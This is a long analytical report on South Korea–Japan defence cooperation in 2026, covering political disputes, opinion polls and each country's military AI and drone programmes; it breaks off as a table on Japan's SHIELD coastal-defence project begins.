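The change in verbs is weaker evidence still. In the Japanese text, the ministers agreed to "continue exchanging views" on technology, which sounds less ambitious than exploring cooperation. The Korean text may go further, but English versions of it differ. Bernama says the ministers agreed to "push for greater cooperation", while Park describes them as "continuing discussions on cooperating", which is close to the Japanese. Yet Park's opening sentence says the two countries "will cooperate in developing" AI for defence, presenting talks as a project, as Reuters' report did in January.

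Talks on defence equipment could matter more than any of this. In Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi* (2026), Koizumi says that he and Ahn agreed to discuss cooperation in defence equipment and technology, in light of Japan's changed policy on transferring arms abroad. Exchanges of views on AI may never produce anything, whereas these talks concern equipment that one country might sell to the other or that both might build together.

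The ministers left this out of the Seoul statement. *South Korea, Japan defense chiefs reaffirm Korean Peninsula denuclearization at Seoul talks* (Jeon, 2026), which summarises the statement and draws on South Korean sources, does not mention it either. Koizumi is unlikely to have invented the agreement, since he and his South Korean counterpart seemed to be on good terms and had just played table tennis as partners. More likely, the South Koreans accepted the talks but did not want to publicise them. Seoul has not confirmed the agreement, so the evidence for it is still the Japanese account.

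In October, Lee and Ando agreed to push for cooperation and exchanges in fields "such as" AI and unmanned systems, according to a South Korean defence ministry announcement reported in The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm cooperation* (2026). Japan does not seem to have published its own account. Pushing for cooperation goes further than exploring it, but the deputies named no project, budget or deadline, and neither had their ministers in January.

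### A new minister in Seoul

Ahn left office before the October talks. He spoke to Koizumi once more, in a call on 15 September, and a week later President Lee approved Kang Shin-chul's appointment as defence minister, as The Korea Times reported in *Lee approves appointments of finance, defense, land minister nominees* (2026).

The deputies met 17 days after Kang's appointment, although Ahn's departure could have slowed the talks. Ahn and Koizumi had made much of their friendship, visiting each other's home towns and playing table tennis on each trip. But the technology talks depend less on the ministers' rapport than on officials like Lee Doo-hee, who represented South Korea's defence ministry in October, as he had in May and September. The yearly visits do depend on the ministers. Ahn and Koizumi had already completed the exchange for 2026, so Kang will not have to show until 2027 whether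 he means to continue the visits.

The October talks are the latest publicised step on AI or unmanned systems. In early November Koizumi discussed regional defence cooperation with the commander of US Forces Korea, according to The Korea Herald's *USFK chief, Japanese defense minister discuss regional defense cooperation* (2026), but that meeting was between Japan and the US military. Working-level officials from Seoul and Tokyo may have met since then without announcing it, as they apparently did for the AI talks earlier in the year.

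## What political disputes could stop the cooperation?

Between November 2025 and September 2026, South Korea and Japan quarrelled over two islets and a war shrine, and failed to agree on sharing military supplies. Neither government has reported cancelling a meeting on AI because of these disputes. But the islet dispute delayed a naval exercise by seven months, and the shrine dispute probably prevented a meeting between the defence ministers.

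### The islets and the refuelling refusal

South Korea controls the small, rocky islets in the Sea of Japan that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, but Japan also claims them. Japan incorporated them in 1905, five years before it annexed Korea, so many Koreans see the claim as a remnant of colonial rule.

In November 2025 South Korea asked Japan to refuel the Black Eagles aerobatic team on its way to an air show in Dubai. Japan refused because one of the team's aircraft had taken part in what South Korea considered a routine drill over the islets, according to The Korea Times' *Japan's defense chief in Korea for deeper defense ties* (2026). Japan may have feared that helping the team would look like accepting South Korean control of the islets. The dispute halted defence exchanges and delayed SAREX from November until June.

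Ahn and Koizumi agreed by telephone in December to settle the matter. In late January Japan refuelled the team in Okinawa on its way to a defence show in Saudi Arabia, the first time Japanese forces had refuelled a South Korean military aircraft. The settlement covered only the fuel, and neither government changed its position on the islets. South Korea did not promise to stop flying there, so Japan could refuse again after another drill. The regular refuelling that officials discussed in June would carry the same risk.

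### Koizumi's visit to the Yasukuni Shrine

On 15 August 2026 Koizumi visited the Yasukuni Shrine. It honours Japan's war dead, including 14 wartime leaders labelled Class A war criminals because they were accused of planning aggressive war. South Koreans celebrate 15 August, the anniversary of Japan's surrender in 1945, as their liberation from Japanese rule.

Koizumi had often visited Yasukuni Shrine on 15 August before he became defence minister. This time he walked past reporters without commenting, but the previous October he had said it was natural in any country to honour those who had died for it. An AP report, published in The Korea Times as *Japan's Takaichi skips controversial Yasukuni Shrine visit* (2026), described this visit as more contentious because he was now in charge of expanding Japan's military and its arms sales. Prime Minister Takaichi stayed away, apparently to protect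 relations with China and South Korea, but sent a cash offering as party leader. Three other cabinet ministers went, according to Park Ji-eun's *Government "Deplores" Japan's 15 August Yasukuni Visits* (2026).

South Korea protested the same day. Its foreign ministry called the visits and offerings "anachronistic and historically oblivious" (The Korea Times, *Korea denounces Japanese officials' visits to Yasukuni Shrine*, 2026) and summoned a senior Japanese diplomat. Kim Hak-jo, the defence ministry's director general for international policy, summoned Japan's defence attaché, Takeshi Nagayoshi, to protest specifically about Koizumi. South Korea's ruling and opposition parties both condemned the visit, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), so the government was under no pressure at home to ignore it.

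Koizumi then missed the Seoul Defense Dialogue, an annual security forum that opened on 7 September. Many people had expected him to attend because he and Ahn had been meeting often and his predecessor had gone in 2025. The Korea Herald's *Japan's defense minister to skip annual security dialogue in Seoul* (2026) linked his absence to the shrine visit but called the exact reason unclear. Koizumi may have chosen to stay away, or the South Koreans may have preferred not to host him.

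Working contacts recovered quickly. Deputy minister Ando went to the forum instead and held talks there with Lee Doo-hee only 24 days after the shrine visit. The Korea Herald reported that they agreed to maintain communication and keep working on defence exchanges.

Ahn and Koizumi spoke by video on 15 September. The Korea Herald's *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, Japan agree on defense cooperation* (2026) gives South Korea's account of the call. Ahn reaffirmed the trust the two countries had built during his tenure and offered condolences for an earthquake in Japan, and both men supported cooperation based on "mutual understanding". But the newspaper also wrote that relations between the defence officials had soured. The deputies met again in October and discussed AI and unmanned systems.

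A similar visit two years earlier also did little lasting harm. Minoru Kihara, the minister who settled the radar dispute in June 2024, went to Yasukuni that August while still in office, and the second round of Freedom Edge went ahead later that year.

### The supply agreement that Japan wants

An acquisition and cross-servicing agreement (ACSA) lets two militaries supply each other with fuel, food, ammunition, spare parts and transport. It sets the terms for requests and payment in advance, so officials do not have to negotiate each case. An ACSA would have made refuelling the Black Eagles simpler, but Japan could still have refused, because these agreements do not usually oblige either side to help.

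South Korea and Japan discussed an ACSA in 2012, under President Lee Myung-bak. Park Ji-won attributed its failure to a fierce public backlash in South Korea, where people feared that it would open the way for Japan's Self-Defense Forces to enter Korean territory. South Korea cancelled a separate agreement on military intelligence just before the signing ceremony, and some accounts mistakenly say that this was the ACSA. The two countries eventually signed the intelligence agreement in 2016 as GSOMIA.

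Japan already has ACSAs with the United States, Australia, Britain and others. One with South Korea would help the two forces support each other in exercises or a crisis. The need has grown with North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes and with three-way cooperation with the United States, according to Seoul Shinmun's *What Is the Korea–Japan Military Logistics Agreement?* (2026). Observers cited by The Korea Times also thought Japan was trying to make room for wider military cooperation later, which is much the same prospect that worries South Korean opponents.

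The agreement came up when Ahn and Koizumi met in Singapore on 30 May. Soon afterwards, a South Korean defence ministry spokesman flatly denied that his government was considering signing one, according to the Chinese-language outlet Chinese Press (2026), which drew on Korean and Hong Kong reports.

At a press conference on 8 June, a Japanese reporter asked President Lee Jae Myung about the ACSA. Lee said he had told Takaichi that public feeling made it difficult to accept for now. This was the first official confirmation that the two leaders had discussed it, according to Global Times' *South Korean president says sincere apology from Japan for colonial rule* (2026), citing the Korean newspaper The Hankyoreh. Lee also said "there is a practical need for it", and added that he would be scolded for saying so.

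Lee compared Korea to a man whose attacker puts him in hospital and then wants to shake hands. He said the two could become real friends only if the attacker apologised sincerely and promised never to do it again. He called the problem one of feeling rather than compensation, but did not say which words, from which Japanese leader, would be enough. Takaichi has said that she belongs to a postwar generation with no responsibility for Japan's past actions and that she does not intend to apologise. An ACSA is therefore unlikely while both leaders hold to these positions.

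Some reporting made Lee's refusal sound broader than it was. Park Chan-kyong (2026), in *‘Attacker would need to say sorry’*, wrote that Lee had ruled out expanding military ties any time soon. Yet the two navies had held SAREX the day before Lee spoke, and 20 days later his defence minister agreed to develop that exercise further and continue discussing AI. Lee also said disagreements over history and territory were no reason to give up cooperation in other areas. In practice, his government accepts talks, visits and rescue drills, but not an agreement that could bring Japanese troops and ammunition to Korea.

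### The case for and against closer ties

South Koreans who favour closer defence ties with Japan cite North Korea and its partners as the main reason. Park Chan-kyong described increasing pressure on both countries to cooperate as North Korea, China and Russia grow closer. Seoul Shinmun reported that Chinese leader Xi Jinping arrived in Pyongyang on the day of Lee's press conference.

Opponents mainly argue that Japan has not properly faced its colonial past and should not gain a military role in Korea until it does. Several civic groups rallied in central Seoul on 18 May to demand an end to military cooperation with Japan. Lee also said that cooperation with Japan, including three-way cooperation with the United States, required caution for now, and that Northeast Asia should eventually move towards a multilateral security framework. At the same press conference he called for continued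 dialogue with North Korea (Bahk, 2026, *President reaffirms phased approach toward NK denuclearization*). A closer military partnership with Japan could make that dialogue harder.

Japan's government is arguing for closer ties, and its dispute with China gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with South Korea. The obstacles in Japan are mostly political demands that conflict with cooperation, rather than objections to cooperation itself. Conservatives want ministers to defend Japan's claim to Takeshima and to honour the war dead at Yasukuni, and doing either can set off a dispute with South Korea.

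### What the polls found

South Koreans and Japanese have warmed to each other. In the fullest recent survey, the South Korean think tank East Asia Institute and the International House of Japan polled 1,547 South Koreans and 1,552 Japanese on 17–21 July 2026 (Lee Won-ji, *Over Half of Koreans "Like Japan"*, 2026). Among South Koreans, 54.3% had a favourable impression of Japan, the highest share since 2013, and 38.5% had an unfavourable one. Only 12.3% had a favourable impression in 2020, after the forced labour rulings and a trade dispute. The share of Japanese with a positive view of South Korea rose from 24.8% to 35.3% in a year.

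Of the South Koreans surveyed, 47.9% agreed that security cooperation with Japan should expand beyond its present level, up from 42.9% a year earlier. 34.1% thought the two countries could cooperate in future only once they had resolved their historical disputes, while 42.2% thought continued cooperation would gradually resolve them. Lee's demand for an apology before full military cooperation is closer to the first view.

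Lee may still have judged the public correctly. "Security cooperation" could mean sharing warnings of missile launches, which is much easier to support than an agreement covering ammunition, and even with this general wording, support fell short of a majority. People who support cooperation may also care less about it than opponents do, and the opposition to the ACSA in 2012 was intense. On this evidence, Lee could probably defend more cooperation than his government has allowed, but an ACSA would still be risky.

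In May 2026 the newspapers Yomiuri Shimbun and Hankook Ilbo polled people in both countries about relations between them. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported in *Takaichi–Lee Exchanges Pay Off* that 66% in South Korea and 59% in Japan called relations good, both the highest since the series began in 2010. Seoul Shinmun reported that people aged 18 to 39 were especially positive.

In a survey of 1,424 Japanese that Japan's Cabinet Office published in November, 61.8% felt close to South Korea and 58.9% called relations good, both the highest since the present method began in 2020, according to Kim Hyo-jin's *62% of Japanese "Feel Close to South Korea"* (2026). By contrast, 86.4% did not feel close to China. The July survey's 35.3% measured positive views of South Korea rather than closeness to it, so the difference between 35.3% and 61.8% does not show that opinion jumped within months.

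Both surveys of South Koreans predate Koizumi's shrine visit and cannot show whether it changed opinion there.

### Reactions in China and North Korea

Chinese state media have drawn attention to the disputes over history. Xinhua's *Japanese defense minister visits notorious Yasukuni Shrine on WWII surrender anniversary* (2026) described Koizumi's visit as hurting the feelings of people in China, South Korea and other countries that Japan had attacked. Global Times reported Lee's remarks on the ACSA at length, then added criticism of Yasukuni that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had made on 19 May, almost three weeks before Lee's press conference. China has an interest in this coverage because South Koreans are less likely to want a military partnership with Japan when they are thinking about its war record.

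North Korea has protested mainly against exercises involving the United States. After the first Freedom Edge exercise in 2024, its foreign ministry compared the partnership between the United States, South Korea and Japan to an Asian NATO. Neither North Korea nor China appears to have responded publicly to the talks on AI.

### Did the 2026 quarrel do less damage than that of 2018–2019?

The shrine dispute disrupted defence contact far less than the crisis that began with the radar incident. The refuelling dispute falls between the two.

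| | 2018–2019 | November 2025 – January 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Alleged radar targeting, alongside the forced labour rulings | A drill over the islets | Koizumi's shrine visit |
| Senior contact | Stopped for the first half of 2019 | Ministers spoke by telephone in December | Koizumi missed one forum; deputies met after 24 days and ministers spoke after 31 |
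| SAREX | Lapsed until 2026 | Delayed by seven months | Not due |
| Settlement | June 2024, without agreement on the facts | Japan refuelled the team in January | None announced |

Comparing the two disputes does not prove that the relationship has become stronger, because their causes were too different. The earlier crisis, which nearly ended GSOMIA, began with an alleged threat to an aircraft's crew, while the one in August 2026 followed one minister's visit to a shrine. The visit was a smaller provocation and would probably have done less damage even if nothing else had changed.

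Kihara's visit in 2024 is a closer match, and cooperation continued after that too. The two visits suggest that South Korea will protest when a Japanese defence minister goes to Yasukuni but will not end working contacts over it. They are little help in predicting how either government would handle a collision at sea or another alleged radar targeting.

The refuelling dispute is less reassuring, because a drill that South Korea considered routine halted exchanges only two months after the ministers had agreed to expand them. Relations recovered because both ministers wanted to settle the dispute, and one of them has since left office.

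A visit to Yasukuni by Takaichi would test the cooperation more than Koizumi's. She had repeatedly said she would pray there on 15 August, and only concern for relations with China and South Korea seems to have kept her away in 2026. AP reported that her support was falling rapidly by then, which made right-wing voters more important to her.

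## What AI and unmanned systems is South Korea building?

South Korea is running short of soldiers, and its defence ministry gives this as a main reason for buying unmanned systems. The ministry told a lawmaker in August 2025 that the armed forces had about 450,000 troops, down from about 563,000 in 2019 and 690,000 in the early 2000s. Most men must serve, usually from around the age of 20, and the number of 20-year-old men fell by 30% between 2019 and 2025, to about 230,000. It will fall to about 120,000 in 2043, because South Korea recorded only about 230,000 births in 2023, counting both boys and girls.

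In September 2026 the ministry said it was "pivoting from manpower-heavy forces to a technology-centered military", according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026). Another reason for the change is that South Korea needs more of its own surveillance and communications to take over wartime command of combined South Korean and US forces from an American general. President Lee wants this to happen before his term ends in 2030. The ministry also cites the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and North Korea's growing drone fleet.

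### The "AI transformation" plan

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense calls its AI programme "defence AX", short for AI transformation. Ahn reviewed it with about 30 officials on 18 November 2025, two months before he went to Yokosuka. The ministry's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) lists better administration, more trained specialists and quicker adoption of commercial AI products as short-term aims. In the long term, the ministry wants more weapons that use AI, along with what appear to be two kinds of software: "AI policy staff" to support the minister and "AI combat staff" to assist commanders in battle.

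The ministry is spreading the research over five centres, which it calls hubs. Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, opened the first on 12 October 2026 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Engineers there will train walking robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and check for dangerous chemicals. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, describes the other four, all still planned:

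- Yongsan, in central Seoul, will use classified military data to develop command software.
- Daejeon will work on AI agents, with help from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology.
- Busan will concentrate on maritime logistics.
- Yangjae, in southern Seoul, will develop software that recognises targets for the air force.

A separate scheme, AX Sprint, tests AI that already works in civilian life in military units. Kim Kwan-yong (2026) reported in *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* that it has 20 projects and 40 billion won (about $29 million) of government money until 2027. In the best-known project, a group led by Samsung SDS is developing a military smartphone that can control drones from different manufacturers. At present, each type of drone needs its own control equipment. The phone will also translate speech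 during operations with American troops.

Most of the other AX Sprint projects Kim Kwan-yong lists do not involve weapons. They include turning drone footage into three-dimensional maps, predicting how long equipment will last, forecasting the weather and keeping medical records. These would probably be easier to discuss with Japan than targeting software, since they reveal less about how South Korea would fight.

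The ministry also plans to build a foundation model for defence, a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many military tasks. It presented the idea at a meeting with the industry ministry in June 2026, according to Choi Ran's *Defence and Industry Ministries Cooperate on Defence AI and Exports* (2026).

### What the ministry spends

Parliament passed the 2027 defence budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 721.3 billion won (about $530 million) for AI and manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed craft operate as one unit. That is 45% more than in 2026, according to Lee Jong-yoon's *Next Year's Defence Budget Set at 72.6559 Trillion Won* (2026). MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026) reported that the ministry had asked for somewhat more. The table's earlier drone figures come from Liu Bei's *South Korea's Drone Combat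 System Rapidly Takes Shape* (2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper.

| Billion won | 2026 | 2027, requested | 2027, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and manned-unmanned teaming | 496.8 | 772.7 | 721.3 |
| Drones and defence against drones | about 670 | about 800 | 774.6 |
| Whole defence budget | 67,704 | 73,278 | 72,656 |

The first two rows may overlap, so adding them could count some spending twice. Spending is growing fast by every measure, but other published totals differ because they count different things. *Defence Spending at 73 Trillion Won* (Choi Ran, 2026) gives 1.2 trillion won in the 2027 draft for teaming with AI, robots and drones, while the trade publication GBP gives only 340.2 billion won for AI-based teaming in 2026.

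AI and teaming will take only about 1% of the 2027 defence budget. The draft included 3.3 trillion won for the KF-21, South Korea's new crewed fighter, more than four times the amount for AI and teaming. For now, South Korea is adding unmanned systems to its conventional military rather than replacing it.

The new money includes 28.5 billion won for trials of "physical AI" in jobs that currently take many soldiers, such as transport, guarding bases and handling dangerous materials. Another 56.5 billion won will go towards developing chips for AI weapons. The ministry will also almost double its force of part-time reservists with military experience, from 3,700 to 7,000.

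### What slows the ministry down

Companies need military data to build military AI. Software that recognises tanks learns from many pictures of tanks, preferably taken by the same sensors it will use in the field, but armed forces keep much of this data secret. Before its November 2025 review, the ministry discussed how to give companies better access. The hubs partly address the problem by bringing companies and universities together with the military, and the one in Pangyo will collect its own data from robots.

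A ministry official called the delays in fielding drones and AI "a serious problem" and blamed steps that the procurement law requires (Bahk, 2026, *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement*). These steps are better suited to a fighter jet that will serve for decades than to a cheap drone that may be out of date within a year or two. The ministry wants a separate law and a scheme modelled on the American Blue UAS programme. Officials would test commercial drones in advance and certify those that meet military standards, so that units could get them faster.

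On 1 November 2026 South Korea also replaced its Drone Operations Command, which had a staff of about 280, with a Defense Drone Agency of 100. The command carried out strikes with its own drones, but the agency commands no combat units. It compares what the services ask for, tests equipment and tries to make it compatible, while the army, air force and marines fly the drones themselves. An official said that separate drone units had made it harder to combine drone strikes with artillery and aircraft.

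### How manned-unmanned teaming works

The basic division of labour is simple. Unmanned craft do the most dangerous work at the front, while people command and carry out precision strikes from further back, as Kim Bo-kyoung (2026), in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*, explains. Suppose that the crew of a fighter has to find and destroy an air-defence radar. The mission might go like this:

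1. The crew gives a drone a task over a radio data link, such as searching a valley for radars.
2. The drone flies ahead and steers itself, while the fighter stays out of range of enemy missiles.
3. The drone sends back its position, its remaining fuel and what its sensors have found. Live video takes up a lot of the link's capacity, so software on the drone may pick out likely targets and send only their type and location.
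4. A crew member checks the report and decides whether to attack. The order goes back over the link if the drone is to strike, or the fighter launches its own missile.

Engineers choose whether a human makes the decision in the fourth step, since the technology doesn't require it. They can have the pilot steer the drone throughout, approve each attack, or only set an area and a type of target in advance. They also have to decide whether the drone flies home, waits or carries on when the enemy jams the link. Only a drone that carries on might then attack without anyone having approved the particular target.

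Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), the country's main maker of military aircraft, plans a longer chain of command in which the crewed jet would command a large combat drone, which would in turn control smaller drones launched in the air, according to the defence publisher Janes (2025). Shephard Media's *FIA 2026* reported from the Farnborough air show that a full formation would have one KF-21, four large drones and eight small ones. A crew of one or two cannot steer twelve drones by hand, so the plan depends on drones that can do most of their flying and searching unaided.

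KAI already makes crewed aircraft, drones and helicopters. Its vice president, Shin Dong-hak, said in October 2026 that "what remains is developing the connectivity technology" to link them. That leaves a great deal of work, because the aircraft can't operate as a team without it.

### A worked example: the FA-50 and the AAP

KAI has begun with a smaller team. In late 2026 it announced that an FA-50, a piloted light combat jet, had flown in formation with a jet-powered drone called the Adaptable Aerial Platform (AAP). Liu Bei reports that the flight lasted about 20 minutes, at an altitude of about 2,100 metres and a speed of about 360 kilometres per hour, and that the two aircraft stayed between 9 and 30 metres apart.

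The AAP weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 790 kilometres per hour. KAI paid for its development and first flew it in October 2025. The aircraft is intended for reconnaissance, jamming, striking targets and acting as a decoy. Its AI pilot software is called KAILOT.

At 360 kilometres per hour an aircraft covers 30 metres in about a third of a second, so keeping that distance safely is a real test of flight control. It is not yet a test of teaming. The trials have three stages, and the pilot does not take command of the drone until the second:

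| Stage | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A crewed jet and a drone fly in formation | Completed |
| 2 | The pilot directs the drone in flight; later, four or more drones fly together | Second formation flight planned for December 2026, the larger group within three years |
| 3 | KAI's technology moves to the two-seat KF-21, with a stealthier drone | Planned |

The stealthier drone is the Low-Observable Unmanned Wingman System (LOWUS), a technology demonstrator that is not meant to enter service. The airline and aircraft maker Korean Air is developing it with the state's Agency for Defense Development. In its first teaming test, due in 2027, a pilot will control it directly, according to Janes. The crewed aircraft will be a KA-1 propeller aircraft rather than a fighter, according to BizHanKook's *Armed Forces Day Highlights ‘Unmanned Assets’*.

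These plans include test dates but no date for entering service. If the four-drone flight does not happen until late 2029, South Korean pilots are unlikely to fly operational missions with such drones before 2030.

South Korea's air force intends to pair domestic drones, such as KAI's, only with its KF-21 and FA-50 jets, according to Oh Dong-ryong (2026), in *The Air Force's Two-Track "Loyal Wingman" Plan*. Its American-made F-35A, F-15K and KF-16 fighters would fly with foreign drones, so those teams would depend on foreign suppliers.

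### Small drones and training

The ministry's largest effort by number of people is much less sophisticated. Bahk (2026), in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*, reported in June that the ministry wants to train all 500,000 service members to use drones, under the slogan "500,000 drone warriors". The forces actually had fewer troops than that in 2025, but new conscripts arrive all the time, so the ministry could still train that many over several years.

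South Korea's forces were to receive about 11,000 training drones by the end of 2026 and another 17,000 in 2027, according to Liu Bei. Liu puts the planned total for 2029 at about 110,000 drones of all kinds, including 60,000 for training. The army's own target is about 50,000 training drones by 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles*. Hundreds of thousands of trainees will also need instructors, radio frequencies and safe airspace.

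For combat, the ministry plans to buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030. Some are for short-range reconnaissance, and others are small loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, then crash into it. The ministry is also speeding up K-LUCAS, a long-range loitering munition, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *South Korea to Acquire 20,000 Low-Cost Systems and Fast-Track K-Lucas Loitering Munition*.

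Some of these weapons use AI to find their targets. BizHanKook described a medium-sized attack drone, developed by the Agency for Defense Development and Korean Air, that uses image recognition to identify and strike targets autonomously. BizHanKook didn't report whether a person has to approve the strike. In September 2026 Korean Air showed a swarm of 22 drones at a ministry event in Pocheon, near the border with North Korea. Two of the drones used automatic target recognition for reconnaissance, according to Ham Bong-gyun's *Korean Air Demonstrates AI Drone Swarm and Simultaneous Strike* (2026). A demonstration on a training range does not test whether the swarm would cope with jamming.

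### Larger aircraft, ground robots, ships and the border

The air force has begun operating a large reconnaissance drone that South Korea developed itself, the medium-altitude unmanned aerial vehicle (MUAV). In July 2026, the air force's 39th Reconnaissance Wing released footage of the first one in operation, according to *Air Force Begins Operating First Strategic MUAV* (Oh Dong-ryong, 2026). The ministry has brought full deployment forward by about a year.

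On land, the army hopes that by 2040 it will fight with machines moving ahead of its soldiers. In a demonstration of this on 14 October 2026, it sent a drone, an unmanned vehicle and four-legged robots through a smoke screen ahead of its troops, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). The vehicle closest to service is Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET. It carries about 450 kilograms of supplies at up to 60 kilometres per hour and can follow a soldier without a driver, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield*. Hanwha is also automating the loading of its K9 howitzer, which will cut the crew to three or fewer. This may reduce the number of soldiers the army needs sooner than any robot will, because the army already has the howitzers and crews trained to use them.

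The navy's unmanned vessels are at an earlier stage. In 2024 the government picked the company LIG Nex1 to design a 12-metre unmanned reconnaissance boat.

The army already uses cameras and sensors to help its guards along the border with North Korea. The 2027 draft budget included 50 billion won to improve this system and 169.9 billion won for robots that find and remove explosives. The army has also proposed using AI and robots for surveillance to make up for having fewer troops.

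| Project | Stage in December 2026 | Next date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUAV reconnaissance drone | First aircraft in service | Full deployment from late 2027 to 2028 | The Korea Times |
| Training drones | Entering service | 17,000 more in 2027 | Liu Bei |
| Border surveillance | Fielded; upgrade planned | Upgrade money sought for 2027 | Choi Ran |
| Arion-SMET vehicle | On order since September | First deliveries in 2027 | Bahk |
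| FA-50 and AAP team | In testing | Second formation flight in December 2026 | Liu Bei |
| Phone for controlling drones | In development | Funding runs until 2027 | Kim Kwan-yong |
| Command software from the Yongsan hub | Planned | None given | Jhoo |
| Tank that works with unmanned vehicles | In development | Early to mid-2030s | Kim Bo-kyoung |
| K9A3 howitzer, eventually unmanned | In development | Mid-2030s | Kim Bo-kyoung |

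### Delays, cuts and failed tests

The ministry has not always received the money it wanted for unmanned systems. Its procurement agency asked for 8.8 billion won for the Arion-SMET in 2027, but the government's draft budget included only 350 million, about 4%. A drone for watching the coast got 240 million won of the 43.4 billion requested, and a drone that fires a rifle got less than half of its request. Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026), which published these figures, reported that both drones were late because they had failed to meet performance requirements, but gave no such reason for the Arion-SMET. Parliament may have restored some of the money in December. If it didn't, Hanwha's plan to start deliveries in 2027 looks doubtful.

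The same draft kept 38.4 billion of the 40.3 billion won requested to buy medium-range loitering munitions from abroad. Critics told Financial News that the government was neglecting domestic industry. But an army that needs working weapons soon has good reason to buy foreign ones while domestic models are still failing tests. The government is also supporting domestic manufacturing by lending Korean Air $830 million to expand its work on unmanned and other new aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *South Korea Backs Korean Air’s Uncrewed Aircraft Expansion Plans*.

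Some of the failures have been public. At the Armed Forces Day ceremony in October 2025, the ministry displayed mock-ups of LOWUS and a larger stealth drone because of delays and budget problems. In August 2026, a South Korean loitering munition fell into the sea after two consecutive launches from the amphibious ship Marado, according to Liu Bei in a Chinese military newspaper. He also noted that South Korea wants its military drones to use domestic parts but makes too few of the motors, batteries, flight controllers and radios they need. The newspaper has reason to emphasise such problems, but South Korean critics are at least as harsh.

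One of them is Shin Jong-woo, secretary-general of the Korea Defense and Security Forum, a research group in Seoul. He agreed with handing drones to the individual services but told Bahk that the military did not understand modern drone warfare or how to acquire drones. He said procurement took far too long and the military kept trying to fit drones with expensive systems. The new agency and the proposed certification scheme address the slow procurement. The use of expensive systems is harder to fix by reorganising, because the services will still write their own requirements.

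## What AI and unmanned systems is Japan building?

Like South Korea, Japan is short of people for its armed forces. It wants unmanned systems mainly to find and sink ships that approach its outlying islands, while South Korea's army wants them to advance ahead of its soldiers on land. In its budget request for fiscal 2027 (April 2027 to March 2028), Japan's Ministry of Defense listed AI first and unmanned systems second among its nine priorities.

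### Too few recruits

In fiscal 2023 the Self-Defense Forces recruited just under 10,000 people, about half their target. They ended that year with about 223,500 people for some 247,000 posts, leaving roughly one post in ten empty. The ministry still called recruitment "severe" in its 2026 budget.

Japan's Ministry of Defense argues that unmanned systems can partly make up for its shortage of people. *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026) describes them as an urgent need because the population is shrinking. The ministry's overview of the 2026 budget, *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026), adds that they are cheaper and quicker to buy than conventional equipment, can stay in dangerous places for longer, and require less training.

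This is convincing for small drones and for work such as keeping watch, but less so for a large aircraft like the MQ-9B SeaGuardian, an American surveillance drone that can stay in the air for very long periods. Pilots on the ground still have to fly it and mechanics have to repair it, and the ministry wants outside contractors to train both. The ministry's 2027 request for drone training at the army's own schools was only ¥20 million (about $125,000), plus an amount it had not yet fixed. South Korea, by contrast, plans to train every service member to use drones.

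The ministry does not seem to expect drones to solve the problem. Its 2026 budget includes ¥581 billion for pay, housing and other measures to attract and keep people, about twice the ¥277 billion for unmanned systems.

### A growing budget and an unfinished strategy

That ¥277 billion (about $1.7 billion) is the value of new contracts, which the ministry may pay for over several years. It is two and a half times the 2025 figure but only about 3% of all new defence contracts. Japan's total defence spending for fiscal 2026 is ¥9.04 trillion, including some costs related to American bases.

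Under its current five-year plan, Japan intended to sign ¥1 trillion of contracts for unmanned systems by March 2028. It had allocated about ¥682 billion by the fourth year. The 2027 budget request includes another ¥369 billion for unmanned systems with a stated price, which would take the total past ¥1 trillion. Most of that request, ¥292 billion, is for 17 MQ-9B drones, compared with four in the 2026 budget.

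The final figure for 2027 will probably be higher. The ministry requested a record ¥8.89 trillion (about $55.6 billion) but left many items without a price, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Defense Ministry Eyes Record 8.9-T.-Yen Budget for FY 2027* (2026). It left them open because the government is rewriting the three December 2022 documents that determine what the Self-Defense Forces are for and what they buy: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program.

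Koizumi confirmed in the ministry's white paper, *Defense of Japan 2026*, that the government intends to finish the revision by the end of 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026). According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the ruling party began its own discussions on 11 November, when the ministry was considering five subjects, including drones and the defence of the Pacific coast. On 5 December, the Chinese state site China.com.cn (2026) still described the revision as planned for this year.

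Parts of the drafts have leaked. The new defence strategy would strengthen "denial" together with the United States, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese outlet relaying state television's account of Japanese reports. Denial means making an attack fail rather than punishing the attacker afterwards, and a coastal defence made of many cheap drones suits it rather well. The new security strategy would reduce Japan's reliance on China for minerals, energy and food, according to The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (2026).

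Takaichi is unlikely to abandon any of this. She called for a fundamental revision before winning a landslide on 8 February, as The Strategist noted in *Japan is pushing hard on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### How SHIELD would stop a landing

Japan's main project for using drones in large numbers is SHIELD, short for Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense. "Littoral" means coastal. The ministry wants to have SHIELD in place during fiscal 2027, so by March 2028 at the latest. It combines ten types of unmanned craft:

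| Craft | Branch of the Self-Defense Forces | Job |
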